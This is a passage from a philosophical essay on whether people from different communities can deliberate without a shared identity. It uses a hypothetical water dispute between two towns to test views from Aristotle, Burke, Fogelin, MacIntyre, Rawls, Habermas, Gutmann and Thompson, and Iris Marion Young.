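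Aristotle leaves room for wider inclusion. He says at 1161b that nobody can be friends with a slave as a slave, but that one can be friends with him as a human being, because there seems to be some justice between any human being and anyone else who can share in law or be party to an agreement. Being able to make an agreement is a much weaker requirement than citizenship, and the people of both towns easily meet it.

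### Arguing about a common advantage

Modern scholars have used these texts to work out what deliberation requires. In *Rhetoric and Public Reasoning*, Yack (2006) asks why Aristotle, who did not favor unlimited democracy, seems much more comfortable with unconstrained rhetoric than today's defenders of deliberative democracy. He answers with an Aristotelian account of political deliberation, pieced together from separate arguments in the *Rhetoric*, the *Politics* and the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

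According to Aristotle, political speakers argue mainly about what will benefit or harm the city, and treat justice as secondary (1358b). Their hearers have a reason to test the advice because they will have to live with the result. Deliberation ends in a choice, which Aristotle describes as a union of reasoning and desire (1139b), so a speech must engage its hearers' desires to bring them to a choice. Speakers may therefore appeal to feeling and character as well as argument, while the hearers' own interests and opposing speeches limit these appeals.

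On this account, citizens can be unlike each other and thoroughly partial, but they need an advantage in common. A critic could object that a common advantage itself depends on a shared identity, since "our advantage" had a plain meaning in the Athenian assembly only because the Athenians already knew who "we" were. The two councils have no such "we", but they do have a problem in common, and a speaker can argue that both towns will suffer if the road closes, without calling them one people. Aristotle remarks at 1304b that a common danger unites even the bitterest enemies.

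Belonging to the same community can also make deliberation worse. Yack (1993), in *The Problems of a Political Animal*, argues that the sentiments and commitments that make up a community are often the source of its deepest conflicts. A person can be cheated by strangers but betrayed only by people close to him. Aristotle similarly observed that travelling companions generally fall out over trifles (1263a). Yack describes political community, as Aristotle understood it, as a "conflict-ridden reality" rather than a vision of harmony. Two upstream families who accuse each other of betraying the ancestors may well find it easier to discuss the canal with an engineer from downstream.

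### Keeping one's own judgement

Yack's account leaves room for differences between speaker and hearer. Garsten (2013), in *Rhetoric and Human Separateness in Aristotle*, gives a reason to think that persuasion depends on some of these differences. He starts from Aristotle's remark that people who do not trust themselves on important matters take counsel from others. Taking counsel in some ways extends deliberating alone, because the hearer still judges the suggestions. But it is also quite different in other ways, and Garsten takes these differences to be the subject matter of rhetoric. For instance, an adviser may want something that the hearer does not, so the hearer needs some sign of goodwill.

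Garsten compares this relationship with slavery, which collapses the separateness of persons, and with friendship, which preserves it. A master who gives an order puts his own judgement in place of the slave's, while a friend who gives advice leaves the other person free to refuse it. So if speaker and hearer were completely identical, persuasion would be unnecessary. If an upstream grower already knew and wanted exactly what her neighbour did, he could only tell her what she already thought. Garsten's earlier book, *Saving Persuasion* (2006), distinguishes persuasion, which engages people's own judgement, from manipulating them and from pandering to the opinions they already have. A speaker who relies only on being like the audience runs some risk of pandering.

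*Rhetoric and the Public Sphere* counts Garsten and Yack among the theorists who think that even ideally rational deliberation need not be free of rhetoric.

Garsten's argument leaves open how far apart two people can be before counsel fails, since members of one family are separate persons too. He offers some help when he suggests that the importance of anger in Aristotle's *Rhetoric* reflects the separateness of persons. People get angry when they think someone has slighted them, and they seldom feel slighted by someone whose opinion of them does not matter. If the downstream families are still angry about the sluices, they may still regard the upstream town as owing them consideration, and an apology might do some good.

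### Sacrifice and trust

Danielle Allen's *Talking to Strangers* (2004) is about fellow citizens who have good reason to distrust each other. She begins with a 1957 photograph of Elizabeth Eckford, a Black student whom a white mob kept from attending Central High School in Little Rock, Arkansas. According to *Citizens in Conversation*, a review of the book in *Dissent*, her main theme is sacrifice, which she takes from the novelist Ralph Ellison's reading of African American history and his answer to an essay on Little Rock by the philosopher Hannah Arendt.

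Allen argues that collective decisions never benefit everybody equally. Some people lose so that others can gain more, and democracy is possible only because the losers go along with the result. If the same people lose every time, majority rule gives them little reason to trust the majority. As a review of *Talking to Strangers* (2005) explains, without trust nothing binds the minority and the majority together. Allen proposes that citizens copy the habits of friends, who take turns giving way and remember who gave way last. Rhetoric is one of these habits. Speakers should address the people who would lose from a proposal, acknowledge the loss and say what they will do in return. If the speakers keep their word, the losers have evidence that they can trust them next time.

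The two towns could try this over two droughts. In the first, each town takes thirty measures, so upstream gives up twenty of the fifty it wanted and downstream gives up ten of its forty. In the second, upstream takes forty and downstream takes twenty, so upstream gives up ten and downstream gives up twenty. Each town gives up thirty measures in all. The upstream council has to trust the downstream council between the droughts, and if downstream keeps its promise, both will find the next agreement easier.

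Allen thinks friends need very little similarity. In *friendship and politics*, Levine quotes her description of friendship as "not an emotion, but a practice". She says friends have a shared life, though not an identical one. They live through the same events, in the same climate and under the same social structures, but each sees these differently. Levine adds that Allen is trying to explain why people would enter a reciprocal discussion in the first place, which the philosopher Jürgen Habermas leaves out.

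Levine also points out limits. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who studied a Vermont town meeting and a small urban organisation, thinks that politics can work like friendship only in certain circumstances, and that openly adversarial politics is better elsewhere. Friendship can also suppress interests. Levine imagines the 22 members of a summer seminar choosing an outing. He expects the group to drop a boat trip at once if one member gets seasick, but thinks a member who merely dislikes boats will probably keep quiet so as not to seem a bad friend. The same could happen in a water council, and Levine warns that the burden of keeping quiet may fall unequally.

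### When distrust is justified

The political theorist Joel Olson objected that Allen's emphasis on building trust neglects structural conflict, in which one group benefits from the arrangement that harms another. In such a conflict, the distrust may be justified. If the upstream town controls the only sluices and has closed them before, friendlier meetings will not change who controls the water, and they may lead people downstream to stop demanding a change.

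Olson also thought that Allen neglects rhetoric meant to divide. He wrote about the abolitionist Wendell Phillips, who attacked moderates as well as slaveholders to force people to take sides. A speaker trying to win everybody's trust would have had to speak more mildly about slavery.

Allen can reply that trust has to follow reciprocated sacrifice, so her account does not require people to trust those who exploit them. It implies that where one side makes all the sacrifices, its distrust is reasonable and the arrangement must change. She can also make room for divisive speech, because it can expose hidden sacrifices that citizens must acknowledge before they can reciprocate them. In Dissent's summary, the Little Rock photograph confronted Americans with an ugly reality and shamed them into seeking a more inclusive political order.

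This reply answers the charge that Allen must always prefer conciliation, but it concedes that where one side can impose losses at will, that side may have to give up some power before its goodwill means much. Dery (2015), in *Civic Friendship and Democracy*, concludes that equality and justice ought to be both prerequisites and consequences of civic friendship. They can be both if they grow in stages along with the friendship. The upstream town could fit the sluice gate with two locks and give one key to the downstream council. The families downstream would not need to like anyone upstream to see that nobody could now close the gate without their consent, and they might then be willing to discuss the harder question of how much water each town should have.

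### What an Aristotelian has to hold

A defender of shared identity can still appeal to 1280a–b, where Aristotle denies that a treaty makes two peoples into one city. The Etruscans and the Carthaginians had import agreements and a written alliance, but they had separate magistrates, and neither cared what sort of people the others were. Corinth and Megara would still be two cities even if their walls touched. Members of one city live in the same place, intermarry, and share sacrifices and amusements. Aristotle says that friendship, which he describes as the will to live together, creates these ties.

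By this test the two towns are not one city, and signing an agreement about water would not make them one. But Aristotle is explaining what a city is, not who can reason with whom. The Etruscans and Carthaginians presumably had to exchange arguments before they agreed on a treaty's terms.

An Aristotelian therefore has to hold that people who deliberate together need a common stake, because they deliberate about what they can do and how it will affect them. She also has to hold that they need some trust wherever the facts are uncertain, and that speakers can build it. She doesn't have to hold that they must share an identity before they begin. She can say that a lasting city needs a common spirit and add, as Aristotle does, that people who start without one may acquire it.

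Aristotle's own citizens also shared an education and a city. The Corcyraean envoys won an alliance from an assembly they didn't belong to, which is evidence that a common stake and some trust can be enough for a single decision. Governing together for generations is harder, and Aristotle's eight cases give some reason to expect trouble in the early years. If the two towns set up a permanent river council, an Aristotelian would advise them to decide early who controls the sluices rather than wait until the towns have intermarried.

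## Whether argument needs common premises

The envoys from Corcyra were not Athenians, but they argued from a premise many Athenians already believed, that a war with the Peloponnesians was coming. People can therefore share a premise without sharing an identity, and whether argument between communities is possible depends largely on which of the two it requires.

### Identification

Kenneth Burke gave identity a larger role in persuasion than common premises. In *A Rhetoric of Motives* (1950) he wrote that you persuade a man only insofar as you can talk his language in speech, gesture, tone, image, attitude and idea, "identifying your ways with his". One of his examples is a politician telling an audience of farmers that he was a farm boy. Blakesley explains in *Elements of Dramatism* that identification is not always deliberate, because people may share a belief out of an unconscious wish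 to be at one with somebody. In a passage Blakesley quotes, one person identifies with another when their interests are joined, or when he merely assumes that they are.

Burke does not think a speaker and audience have to start out the same. He describes them as "both joined and separate", and says rhetoric occurs when nobody can be certain where identification ends and division begins.

Burke's claim covers both likeness between speaker and audience and opinions the speaker can build on, although his "only" still makes likeness sound indispensable. "I was a farm boy myself" offers the farmers a likeness that implies nothing about the price of grain. But Burke also says that a speaker who wants to change an audience's opinion in one respect must yield to its opinions in others, and he compares the opinions left in place to the fulcrum of a lever. Opinions used in this way are premises. If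 a downstream farmer believes that children's drinking water should come before irrigation, an upstream speaker can argue from that belief, whether or not the speaker grew up on a farm. Burke's theory is good support for the view that a persuader has to build on something in the audience, but much weaker support for the view that it has to be a common identity.

### Particular and universal audiences

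In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca hold that argument has to begin with what its audience already accepts, much as Aristotle started from accepted opinions. They sort these starting points into claims about reality (facts, truths and presumptions) and claims about what is preferable (values, rankings of values, and general rules such as "the lasting is better than the fleeting"). They think that many audiences share most values and differ more in how they rank them. Two towns may both value piety, fairness and a good harvest, and quarrel because they rank them differently.

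Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca therefore redefine begging the question as a fault in addressing an audience, in which the speaker relies on a premise that the hearers do not grant. "The water is ours, for the prophet gave it to us" begs the question downstream but not upstream, though the words and the logic are the same in both places.

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca also distinguish a particular audience, such as one town council, from the universal audience of all reasonable people. A speaker has to imagine the universal audience from what he knows of other people, and the two admit that each culture has its own version. So an upstream speaker who has never left home may feel sure that any reasonable person would accept the prophet's grant. The best check on such a belief is probably an actual audience of outsiders, so the downstream council could improve an upstream argument by listening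 and objecting.

### When frameworks clash

*The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 1985) makes the best-known argument that some disagreements cannot be settled by argument. It begins with an ordinary exchange between two people on a shopping trip. A man explains his route by saying that he wants to pick up the fish last. His companion replies that they should go to the supermarket last, or the ice cream will melt. Neither mentions that frozen ice cream is better than melted, because both take it for granted. Fogelin calls this kind of exchange "normal". The parties broadly share beliefs and preferences, and they share procedures for settling disputes, such as looking up a baseball statistic in the record book. Even calling someone pig-headed assumes this shared background, since it means that he is resisting reasons he would recognise as good if he had less at stake.

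Fogelin reasons that arguing means giving grounds that the other person finds compelling, and that grounds compel only against a background that neither party doubts. In what he calls "deep" disagreements, the background itself is in dispute because the two sides hold conflicting "framework propositions". He concludes that the conditions for argument do not exist in these cases, which is a stronger claim than that the argument never ends. One of his examples is the dispute over affirmative action quotas. On his analysis, opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assume that a social group can have a claim against another group, so the two sides could agree about every statistic and still disagree about quotas.

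He doubts that stating the framework propositions and discussing them would resolve a deep disagreement, because each proposition belongs to a whole system of mutually supporting beliefs, models and ways of acting. He answers "NONE" to the question of what rational procedure could resolve one, and he follows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in saying that persuasion begins where reasons end. By persuasion he means only the non-rational kind, as when missionaries convert people.

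Fogelin adds that deep disagreements need not be common, because ways of life overlap. Someone who thinks it impious to conserve natural resources, because the second coming is near, might still be an expert on short-term leases. Two communities can therefore disagree deeply about one question and still argue normally about many others. His examples, abortion and quotas, also divide people within the same country. If he is right, a shared identity is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding deep disagreement.

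*Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument* (Phillips, 2008) gives the fullest reply among Fogelin's critics. It objects that Fogelin bases his standard of successful argument on cases where people hardly disagree at all. People who share a great deal do argue by appealing to it, but this does not prove that people who share less cannot argue. Even when beliefs are interconnected, people can pick out one and discuss it, then discuss the beliefs that support it. Phillips grants that this is slow. Two doctors with opposed views on bioethics and only minutes to treat a patient will not resolve their disagreement. But they fail for lack of time, and an argument can take effect gradually, after the conversation has ended.

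On this view arguers need to share some word meanings, but no beliefs about the topic. They also have to let each other speak, communicate sincerely, be able to find where they differ, and be willing to examine any belief that the other challenges and to respond rationally to evidence. The last requirement is demanding, because an upstream believer and a downstream priest could both be willing to follow the evidence but disagree about whether a revelation is evidence. Phillips would have them argue about that too, and they can, but the new argument must start from something that the other side accepts. So Phillips is right that the shared background need not concern the river, but arguers still need some accepted starting point.

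Other critics have narrowed Fogelin's conclusion. Dale Turner and Larry Wright separate his modest claim, that argument cannot resolve some disputes, from the more radical claim that no rational resolution is possible. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, rejects the radical claim. In an example that Phillips reports, two equally credible sources give different figures for a baseball statistic. Feldman points out that both parties ought to suspend judgement until they know more, and that they would then no longer disagree. That may be the right outcome for baseball, but it helps the two towns less, since the river keeps running while their councils wait. Godden, in *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, uses cases drawn mainly from Wittgenstein to argue that reason sometimes helps to resolve deep disagreements.

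*Knowing when Disagreements are Deep* (Adams 2005) points to a practical difficulty as well. Adams takes Fogelin to suggest that parties to a deep disagreement should switch to non-rational persuasion. To follow that advice, they would have to know that their disagreement was deep. They could not infer this from a long failure to agree, because Fogelin says that a dispute can be intense or unresolvable without being deep. They could hardly find out whether it was deep without arguing.

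### Rival traditions

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre observed that the opposing arguments in modern moral debates, such as those about war, are each valid but start from premises with no common measure. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he also argued that standards of rational justification themselves develop within traditions, such as the Aristotelian or the Augustinian, and that nobody can stand outside all traditions to judge between them. It seems to follow that when two traditions conflict, each will win by its own standards and neither side can give the other a reason to change.

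MacIntyre denies that argument between traditions needs common premises, because he thinks a tradition can fail by its own standards. Its members may stop making progress on the problems they set themselves and begin to find contradictions that the tradition gives them no way to resolve. He calls this an epistemological crisis. Some members may by then have learned a rival tradition from within, as one learns a second first language, and may find that it explains why their own tradition ran into these difficulties when their own could not. They then have good reason, by standards they already hold, to concede that the rival is superior in this respect. In a 1977 essay, MacIntyre described Galileo's achievement in similar terms, as a physics that also explained why its medieval predecessors had failed.

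Suppose that upstream priests have always taught that the spring cannot fail while the people keep the rites. The people have kept them, but the spring has failed three summers in a row. A surveyor from downstream shows that deep wells dug ten years ago draw on the groundwater that feeds the spring. This explains the failure and why the teaching seemed reliable in their grandparents' time. The priests can accept her explanation without adopting any downstream doctrine about who owns water.

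MacIntyre's account makes learning between traditions possible but rare, since people whose tradition is doing well by its own standards have no such reason to listen. Jeffrey Stout, in *Ethics after Babel* (1988), gives reasons for more optimism. Drawing on the philosopher Donald Davidson, he argues that people can disagree about something only if they agree about a great deal else, because otherwise they would be talking about different things. He adds that modern people seldom live inside one tradition and usually piece their moral views together from several. This is a strong reply to the view that traditions are closed to one another, but agreement about most things does not guarantee agreement about anything relevant to a dispute. The two towns must share thousands of beliefs about rain and sluices to quarrel about the river at all, but those beliefs may not settle who owns it.

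### Moral strangers

The bioethicist H. Tristram Engelhardt drew a political conclusion from similar premises. In *The Foundations of Bioethics* (1986, revised 1996), he calls people moral strangers if they share too few moral premises and rules of inference to settle a moral controversy by sound argument, and recognise no common authority that could settle it for them. Moral friends share one or the other. Engelhardt argues that no general appeal to reason can turn strangers into friends. For example, showing that liberty should outrank equality requires a standard for ranking values. That standard either assumes the ranking in question or needs a further standard to support it, and so on without end. He concludes that when moral strangers act together, their only source of moral authority is the permission of the people involved.

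Engelhardt allows that moral strangers can be the best of friends in the ordinary sense, so his distinction does not follow the boundaries between communities. He thinks moral strangers can still make agreements, but this solution works worst where doing nothing already favours one side. If the councils act only by mutual permission and the upstream council withholds its permission, the water keeps flowing into the orchards first.

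Kevin Wildes, a former student of Engelhardt's, replied in *Moral Acquaintances* (2000) that the division into friends and strangers leaves out most people. Acquaintances share some moral premises but not others, so they may be able to settle one controversy but not the next. Engelhardt could answer that such overlap is luck and gives the result no authority over anyone outside it. That is a fair point about authority, but it does not show that people who share premises cannot reason from them. Engelhardt's regress is a problem for someone who wants to prove a ranking of values to every possible reasoner, but a speaker addressing a council only has to start from what that council accepts.

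### What an argument requires of its audience

The requirement can be put exactly. Let *B(A)* be the set of claims that an audience *A* accepts, and let *S(A)* be the set of standards of inference that it accepts. A speaker has an argument for a conclusion *c* to *A* if and only if

there is a set of premises *P* ⊆ *B(A)* and a standard *r* ∈ *S(A)* such that *P* supports *c* by *r*.

The condition does not require the speaker to belong to *A* or believe *P*. It is therefore weaker than common ground, which requires all parties to accept the premises, and it does not depend on identity.

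*P* must be consistent, and it must not contain *c* or anything the audience believes only because it believes *c*, or the argument would be circular. An argument that meets these conditions may still fail. If *r* is a standard for what usually follows, other things the audience believes may outweigh *P*. Hearers may also refuse to listen, and if *P* includes a fact for which the speaker is their only source, they have to trust her before that fact enters *B(A)*.

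Fogelin, MacIntyre and Engelhardt each describe a way in which the condition can fail. In a deep disagreement, no suitable *P* exists for the disputed *c*. Between rival traditions, *P* may be available while the audience rejects the standard for inferring *c* from it. Moral strangers may lack both a suitable *P* and a shared standard, as well as a recognised authority whose verdict could have served as a premise. Each failure concerns a particular conclusion, not the speaker's being an outsider. MacIntyre's account of crisis even meets the condition, since members of the failing tradition accept that it has failed and that an explanation of the failure counts in favour of whoever can give it.

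In deliberation both sides argue, so the condition must hold in both directions. But the premises that would persuade the downstream council may be quite different from those that would persuade the upstream council.

### Three arguments about the river

Suppose each town drinks ten measures of water a day. The upstream town wants fifty measures, forty of them for orchards, and the downstream town wants forty, thirty of them for grain.

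One argument uses only premises that both councils accept. The gauge reads sixty measures, each town drinks ten, drinking is more urgent than watering crops, and a more urgent use should be fully supplied before a less urgent one. So each town should get its ten measures before any field gets water. Anyone could present this argument, including a visiting engineer who privately thought the gauge read a little high. But it settles the use of only twenty measures. Forty remain for crops, and the towns want seventy.

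Someone now proposes to divide the forty measures equally, so that each town has thirty in all. Under upstream scripture, whoever receives a gift from heaven owes half of it to a neighbour in need. Downstream priests teach that people should share equally what nobody owns. Each council has an argument for the proposal, though each thinks the other's premise is false. Political philosophers call it *convergence* when people support the same rule for different reasons.

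Convergence also happens in real cases. In the 1970s a US national commission drew up rules for research on human subjects. Albert Jonsen, who was a member, and Stephen Toulmin, who worked for it, recall in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) that commissioners of different faiths and professions usually agreed on what to recommend in particular kinds of cases but gave different reasons. Both men had a theory to defend, and the commissioners were all Americans working to a common brief. Their account is still a fair counterexample to the idea that people must agree on principles before they can reason their way to a joint decision.

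John Rawls, who did most to develop the idea of public reason, thought that convergence was not enough for the basic terms of political life. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) writes that giving justifications to persons and groups "here and there until all are covered" does not supply a basis that citizens can share. Defenders of convergence, including Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, answer that a law is justified to all citizens if each has sufficient reason of their own to accept it. Both sides can agree that the upstream and downstream councils each have an argument for the equal division, but they disagree about whether two separate arguments make it legitimate.

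Rawls also worried about agreements that last only as long as the balance of power. He mentions the Catholics and Protestants of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, who kept a truce although each would have imposed its faith if it had become strong enough. A convergent agreement need not depend on the balance of power. Suppose the upstream town's road to market runs through the downstream town. If the upstream town shares the water only for that reason, a new road over the hills will end the arrangement, but the new road will make no difference if it shares because scripture demands it.

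The weakness of convergence shows when the facts change. The upstream town's reason for the agreement comes from scripture about a neighbour in need. Once a wet spring has filled the downstream cisterns, that reason no longer applies, but the downstream town's reason still does, so each council may sincerely accuse the other of breaking the agreement. The towns would do well to write down when the rule applies, since they can't rely on a common understanding of its purpose.

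Finally, the upstream council asks for a clause declaring that the river belongs to the upstream town by the prophet's grant. The downstream council accepts neither the grant nor any other premise that implies upstream ownership, so nobody can offer it an argument for the clause. Upstream might offer five extra measures in return for a signature, but that would give downstream a reason to sign the clause, not to believe it. New evidence or a change of faith might supply the missing premise. Meanwhile, the councils can leave the clause out, because the division of the water does not depend on it.

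### Arguing from beliefs one does not hold

If the speaker need not believe *P*, a downstream councillor can go to an upstream meeting and argue from upstream scripture. Rawls calls this *conjecture*. The speaker reasons from what she believes, or guesses, are other people's basic doctrines and tries to show them that they can endorse a reasonable political conception, even if they may think they can't. His example is toleration. A person without religious faith might suggest to believers, without asserting it herself, that they could regard equal liberty as the limit God sets to human freedom.

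Reasoning from premises one does not share becomes manipulative when the speaker hides that she does not share them. In one of Phillips's examples, a mother, Xena, tells her son to eat his vegetables because they stop his hair falling out. She doesn't believe this but hopes that he will. In another, Xena reasons from a man's commitments to a conclusion she wants him to accept, but makes clear that she does not share those commitments. Rawls accordingly requires conjecture to be "sincere and not manipulative", so speakers must explain their intentions and say openly that they do not assert the premises. An open speaker asserts that *P* supports *c*, which she can honestly believe while rejecting *P*. Her hearers remain free to answer that she has misread their scripture, or to give up *P* when they see what follows from it.

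Suppose the councillor says, "I don't believe that a prophet gave you this river. But your own book tells you to give half of such a gift to a neighbour in need, and we are in need." An upstream priest may reply that "neighbour" in that verse means a fellow believer. If he is right, she was mistaken about what her audience accepts, and her argument fails. Rawls expects such corrections, since he says the misunderstanding may be "equally on ours", meaning on the speaker's part.

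Baldwin Wong (2018) adds open-mindedness to honesty: the speaker must be willing to revise her own views, even her liberal ones, if she hears compelling reasons. Stevens and Clayton, in *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, accept both conditions but doubt that meeting them is enough. They argue that an outsider addressing religious citizens who reject basic liberal principles may be sincere without seeming so. These citizens may think her political aim has biased her reading of their faith, or find it arrogant of her to explain it to them. If she honestly says that she thinks their doctrine is false, she may seem even less committed to it. They may also deny that she has the standing to interpret it, however good her interpretation is. Stevens and Clayton therefore recommend leaving most of this work to fellow believers who already accept liberal principles.

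They present this as a matter of pragmatism, offer no data for it, and acknowledge that which strategy works better is an empirical question. They also do not claim that outsiders never succeed. They discuss Bernie Sanders, who in 2015 told students at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution, that he did not share their faith and then quoted the New Testament to them on inequality. They suggest that his Jewish background made him seem less biased to Christians than a Muslim or an atheist would have. If so, his partial similarity to the students helped him get a hearing, though his argument relied on verses they already accepted.

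Schwartzman's *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012) defends the practice against charges of insincerity and cultural imperialism, and against the objection that outsiders lack the authority to interpret a faith. According to Stevens and Clayton, he suggests that speakers can answer the last objection by setting out their scholarly credentials. Some believers will say that nobody can understand their doctrine without living it. One possible reply is that a doctrine outsiders can never adequately learn is hardly a suitable basis for exercising power over them. This is a good reply when the doctrine is supposed to justify a law, but it may not persuade the believers.

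Relying on insiders also has drawbacks. A believer who presses an unwelcome reading of scripture on his own congregation may be called a heretic, and Stevens and Clayton concede that outsiders may do better where insiders would risk ostracism or worse. If an upstream orchard grower would lose his place at the shrine for saying that the neighbours are owed half the water, the downstream councillor may have to quote the verse herself.

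## How deliberative democrats describe reasoning among strangers

A speaker who argues from another community's scripture has to learn it first, and her argument will mean nothing to hearers of a third faith. Deliberative democrats have looked for a way of reasoning that strangers can use without studying each other's doctrines. The best-known versions come from Jürgen Habermas, from John Rawls, and from Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson. In all of them, participants should assume certain things about how the other side will behave in the argument, but they don't have to be alike or assume much else about each other.

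### A rule that everyone affected could accept

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), the German philosopher Habermas states what he calls the discourse principle. Slightly simplified, it reads:

A norm is valid if and only if everyone whom it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse.

Deliberative democrats count everyone whom a rule might affect, whatever their town or creed. A downstream family counts because an upstream rule might dry out its field. A rule's validity depends on whether these people could agree to it, so one stubborn council's refusal does not make it invalid, and both councils' signatures do not make it valid if they signed under threat.

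Habermas derives the meaning of "rational discourse" from the practice of arguing. He thinks that people who seriously try to convince each other already assume that the discussion excludes nobody with something relevant to say, that everyone has an equal chance to speak, that speakers mean what they say, and that better reasons will decide the outcome without coercion. He knows that real meetings fall short of this, but he claims that people who give up these assumptions also stop regarding what they are doing as argument. If the upstream delegates learn that the downstream town will fine its own delegates for any concession, they may keep talking, but they will start to bargain, because their reasons can no longer have any effect.

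Participants in a deliberation have to believe that the other party understands reasons, is honest, and would give way to a better argument. They don't need to know the other party's religion or ancestry, or whether it likes them. This trust concerns only conduct in the discussion, and they can withdraw it when that conduct changes.

*Patriotic Not Deliberative* objects to the sincerity requirement because exaggeration, flattery and the occasional tactful white lie can sometimes help to reconcile people. This is plausible when an upstream delegate praises bread he finds heavy, but much less plausible when he exaggerates how much water his trees need, since the councils will use that figure to divide the river.

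Habermas requires little of strangers when they start deliberating, but more by the time they agree. He accepts that people may compromise for different reasons. But in a passage Gormley quotes in *Deliberation, unjust exclusion, and the rhetorical turn*, Habermas insists that people who reach a real consensus by arguing must all be convinced by "identical reasons". He would therefore call the two towns' convergence on an equal division a compromise.

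### Reasons that other citizens could accept

Rawls applies public reason only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. It binds judges, officials and candidates for office most directly. Ordinary citizens comply by asking, as if they were legislators, which laws they could support with reasons that other citizens might reasonably accept. Rawls calls this a duty of civility and makes it a moral duty because a legal one would interfere with freedom of speech.

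The duty allows religious argument, subject to what Rawls calls the proviso. Citizens may introduce religious or other comprehensive doctrines into political discussion at any time, provided that sufficient political reasons for the same proposal follow in due course. An upstream priest could begin with the prophet's grant if he or an ally later gave the downstream council a reason it could assess. Either might point out that farmers who lose a crop can sow again next spring, while a dead orchard takes ten years to replace.

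For Rawls, a citizen must believe that others regard her as free and equal, and that they will offer fair terms and keep to them if she does. She may still find their views about God and the good life alien. Rawls expects free people to go on disagreeing about such things, so a baffling creed is no evidence that the person who holds it is unreasonable. But in a dispute about public money for church schools, he says, people who know little about each other's doctrines may come to doubt each other's loyalty to basic political values. He recommends that they then explain how their own doctrines support those values. Their opponents would learn enough to trust them without having to find the doctrines convincing.

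Strangers do need some agreement about justice. Cohen's *Reflections on Democracy's Fragility* quotes Rawls's earlier warning that without it "distrust and resentment corrode the ties of civility". In Rawls's theory, a shared sense of fairness serves much of the purpose that other theorists assign to a shared identity.

### Taking opponents seriously

Gutmann and Thompson's principle of reciprocity extends further into everyday politics. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, they ask citizens to appeal to principles that people seeking fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject. They also ask citizens to presume that an opponent's position deserves an answer on its merits, and not to explain it away as poor judgement, bad motives or culture unless they can show this in the particular case. The upstream council would break this rule if it assumed that grain farmers ask for forty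 measures because they have always been greedy.

Gutmann and Thompson ask for more goodwill than Habermas does, since each side has to treat the other's position as one a decent and intelligent person could hold. The two sides may still disagree, but Gutmann and Thompson recommend an "economy of moral disagreement", in which people look for justifications that minimise their differences with opponents. On homosexual unions, for example, a state could give all couples the same legal rights without requiring religious associations to recognise any of them.

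According to Gutmann and Thompson, some deliberative democrats hope that citizens will find common ground "at the deepest level of their social identities". Gutmann and Thompson side with the pluralists, who reply that if moral differences are that deep, only repression could eliminate them from politics. In this account, even the theorists who want a shared identity treat it as something deliberation might achieve, rather than a condition for starting.

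### Fellow citizens

Rawls, Gutmann and Thompson write mostly about citizens, who are members of a political society. Rawls describes citizenship as a relation within a social structure that people "enter only by birth and exit only by death". If the two towns were separate states, the duty of civility would not require the upstream council to justify itself to the downstream council. Rawls later sketched another form of public reason for relations between peoples, but it also requires the parties to recognise each other as equals.

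Habermas's principle covers both towns because the rule affects both. Membership matters once he applies the principle to legislation, since legitimate laws need the assent of the citizens of the state that makes them. He also thinks these citizens need a common loyalty, but to constitutional principles rather than descent.

Fellow citizenship is a legal status, however, and people can hold it without feeling that they belong together. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), the political theorist Iris Marion Young mentions that many French people deny that being French matters much to who they are. Two such people can still argue about pensions, because the same parliament will set both their pensions.

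People also give reasons to foreigners. Gutmann and Thompson describe how the American government tried to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq beforehand, at the United Nations as well as in Congress. Each side suspected that the other's reasons were pretexts, and the invasion cut the argument short. But the government had publicly given reasons, such as Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, that its critics could later test and find inadequate. The deliberation was poor, but a common citizenship would not obviously have improved it, since the members of Congress debating the war at the same time were fellow citizens.

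In a more troubling case, Oregon had to decide in the early 1990s which treatments to fund under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. A state commission ranked treatments mainly by cost and benefit, and put capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, it held community meetings where it asked participants to think and speak "in the first person plural", as members of a statewide community. Gutmann and Thompson report that most observers thought the revised list was better, and that legislators found more money once they saw which treatments they would have to cut. But most participants were not among the poor citizens whom the rationing would affect most. Speaking as one community may have made participants more generous, but it may also have made the absence of those poor citizens harder to notice.

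### Young's case against starting from unity

Young argues that appeals to unity often hide such absences. She is replying to critics, among them the political theorist Jean Elshtain, who fear that feminist, Black and gay movements split the public into selfish groups. Elshtain wants citizens to set aside their particular affiliations when they look for a common good. Young answers that in an unequal society the powerful can usually pass off their own priorities as everyone's. If the upstream town defines the common good as "keeping the valley green", it puts orchards ahead of grain, which turns yellow before harvest.

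In an earlier essay, *Communication and the Other* (1996), Young gives two further reasons not to treat unity as the starting point. People in a diverse society cannot count on sharing enough understandings to begin from. And if they did share them, deliberation would mostly uncover what they already agreed on, so they would have little to learn from people unlike themselves.

Young's alternative treats differences in social position as a source of knowledge. She claims that people in similar positions meet similar obstacles, which people in other positions may never see. She does not claim that all women or all Muslims think alike, and she criticises movements that define their members by some essential trait. People can't be sure they have set aside their own interests just by trying to be impartial, so they need others to question them. An upstream clerk may honestly believe that a rule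 is fair because it shuts every sluice at midnight, until a downstream baker tells him that she draws her water then.

Young thinks that political cooperation still requires some unity. People must acknowledge that their actions affect each other, commit to settling conflicts peacefully and by rules, and see themselves as members of one polity. By membership she means only that they follow agreed and publicly acknowledged procedures, which does not require "mutual identification". The two councils would meet her conditions once they had settled who may speak at their joint meetings and how they will vote.

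Young also wants to add greeting, rhetoric and narrative to argument. *Elements of communicative democracy*, on the course site Internet: Knowledge and Community, quotes her as recommending them where people lack "significant shared understanding". Greeting covers the courtesies people use to acknowledge each other before they agree on anything. Rhetoric adapts what a speaker says to the audience and occasion. Narrative can convey what people in a particular position have been through, why they value what they do, and how the whole society looks from that position. For example, upstream growers who think their downstream neighbours hoard water may change their minds when a woman from downstream explains that, after a summer of mud, her mother never again let the cistern fall below half.

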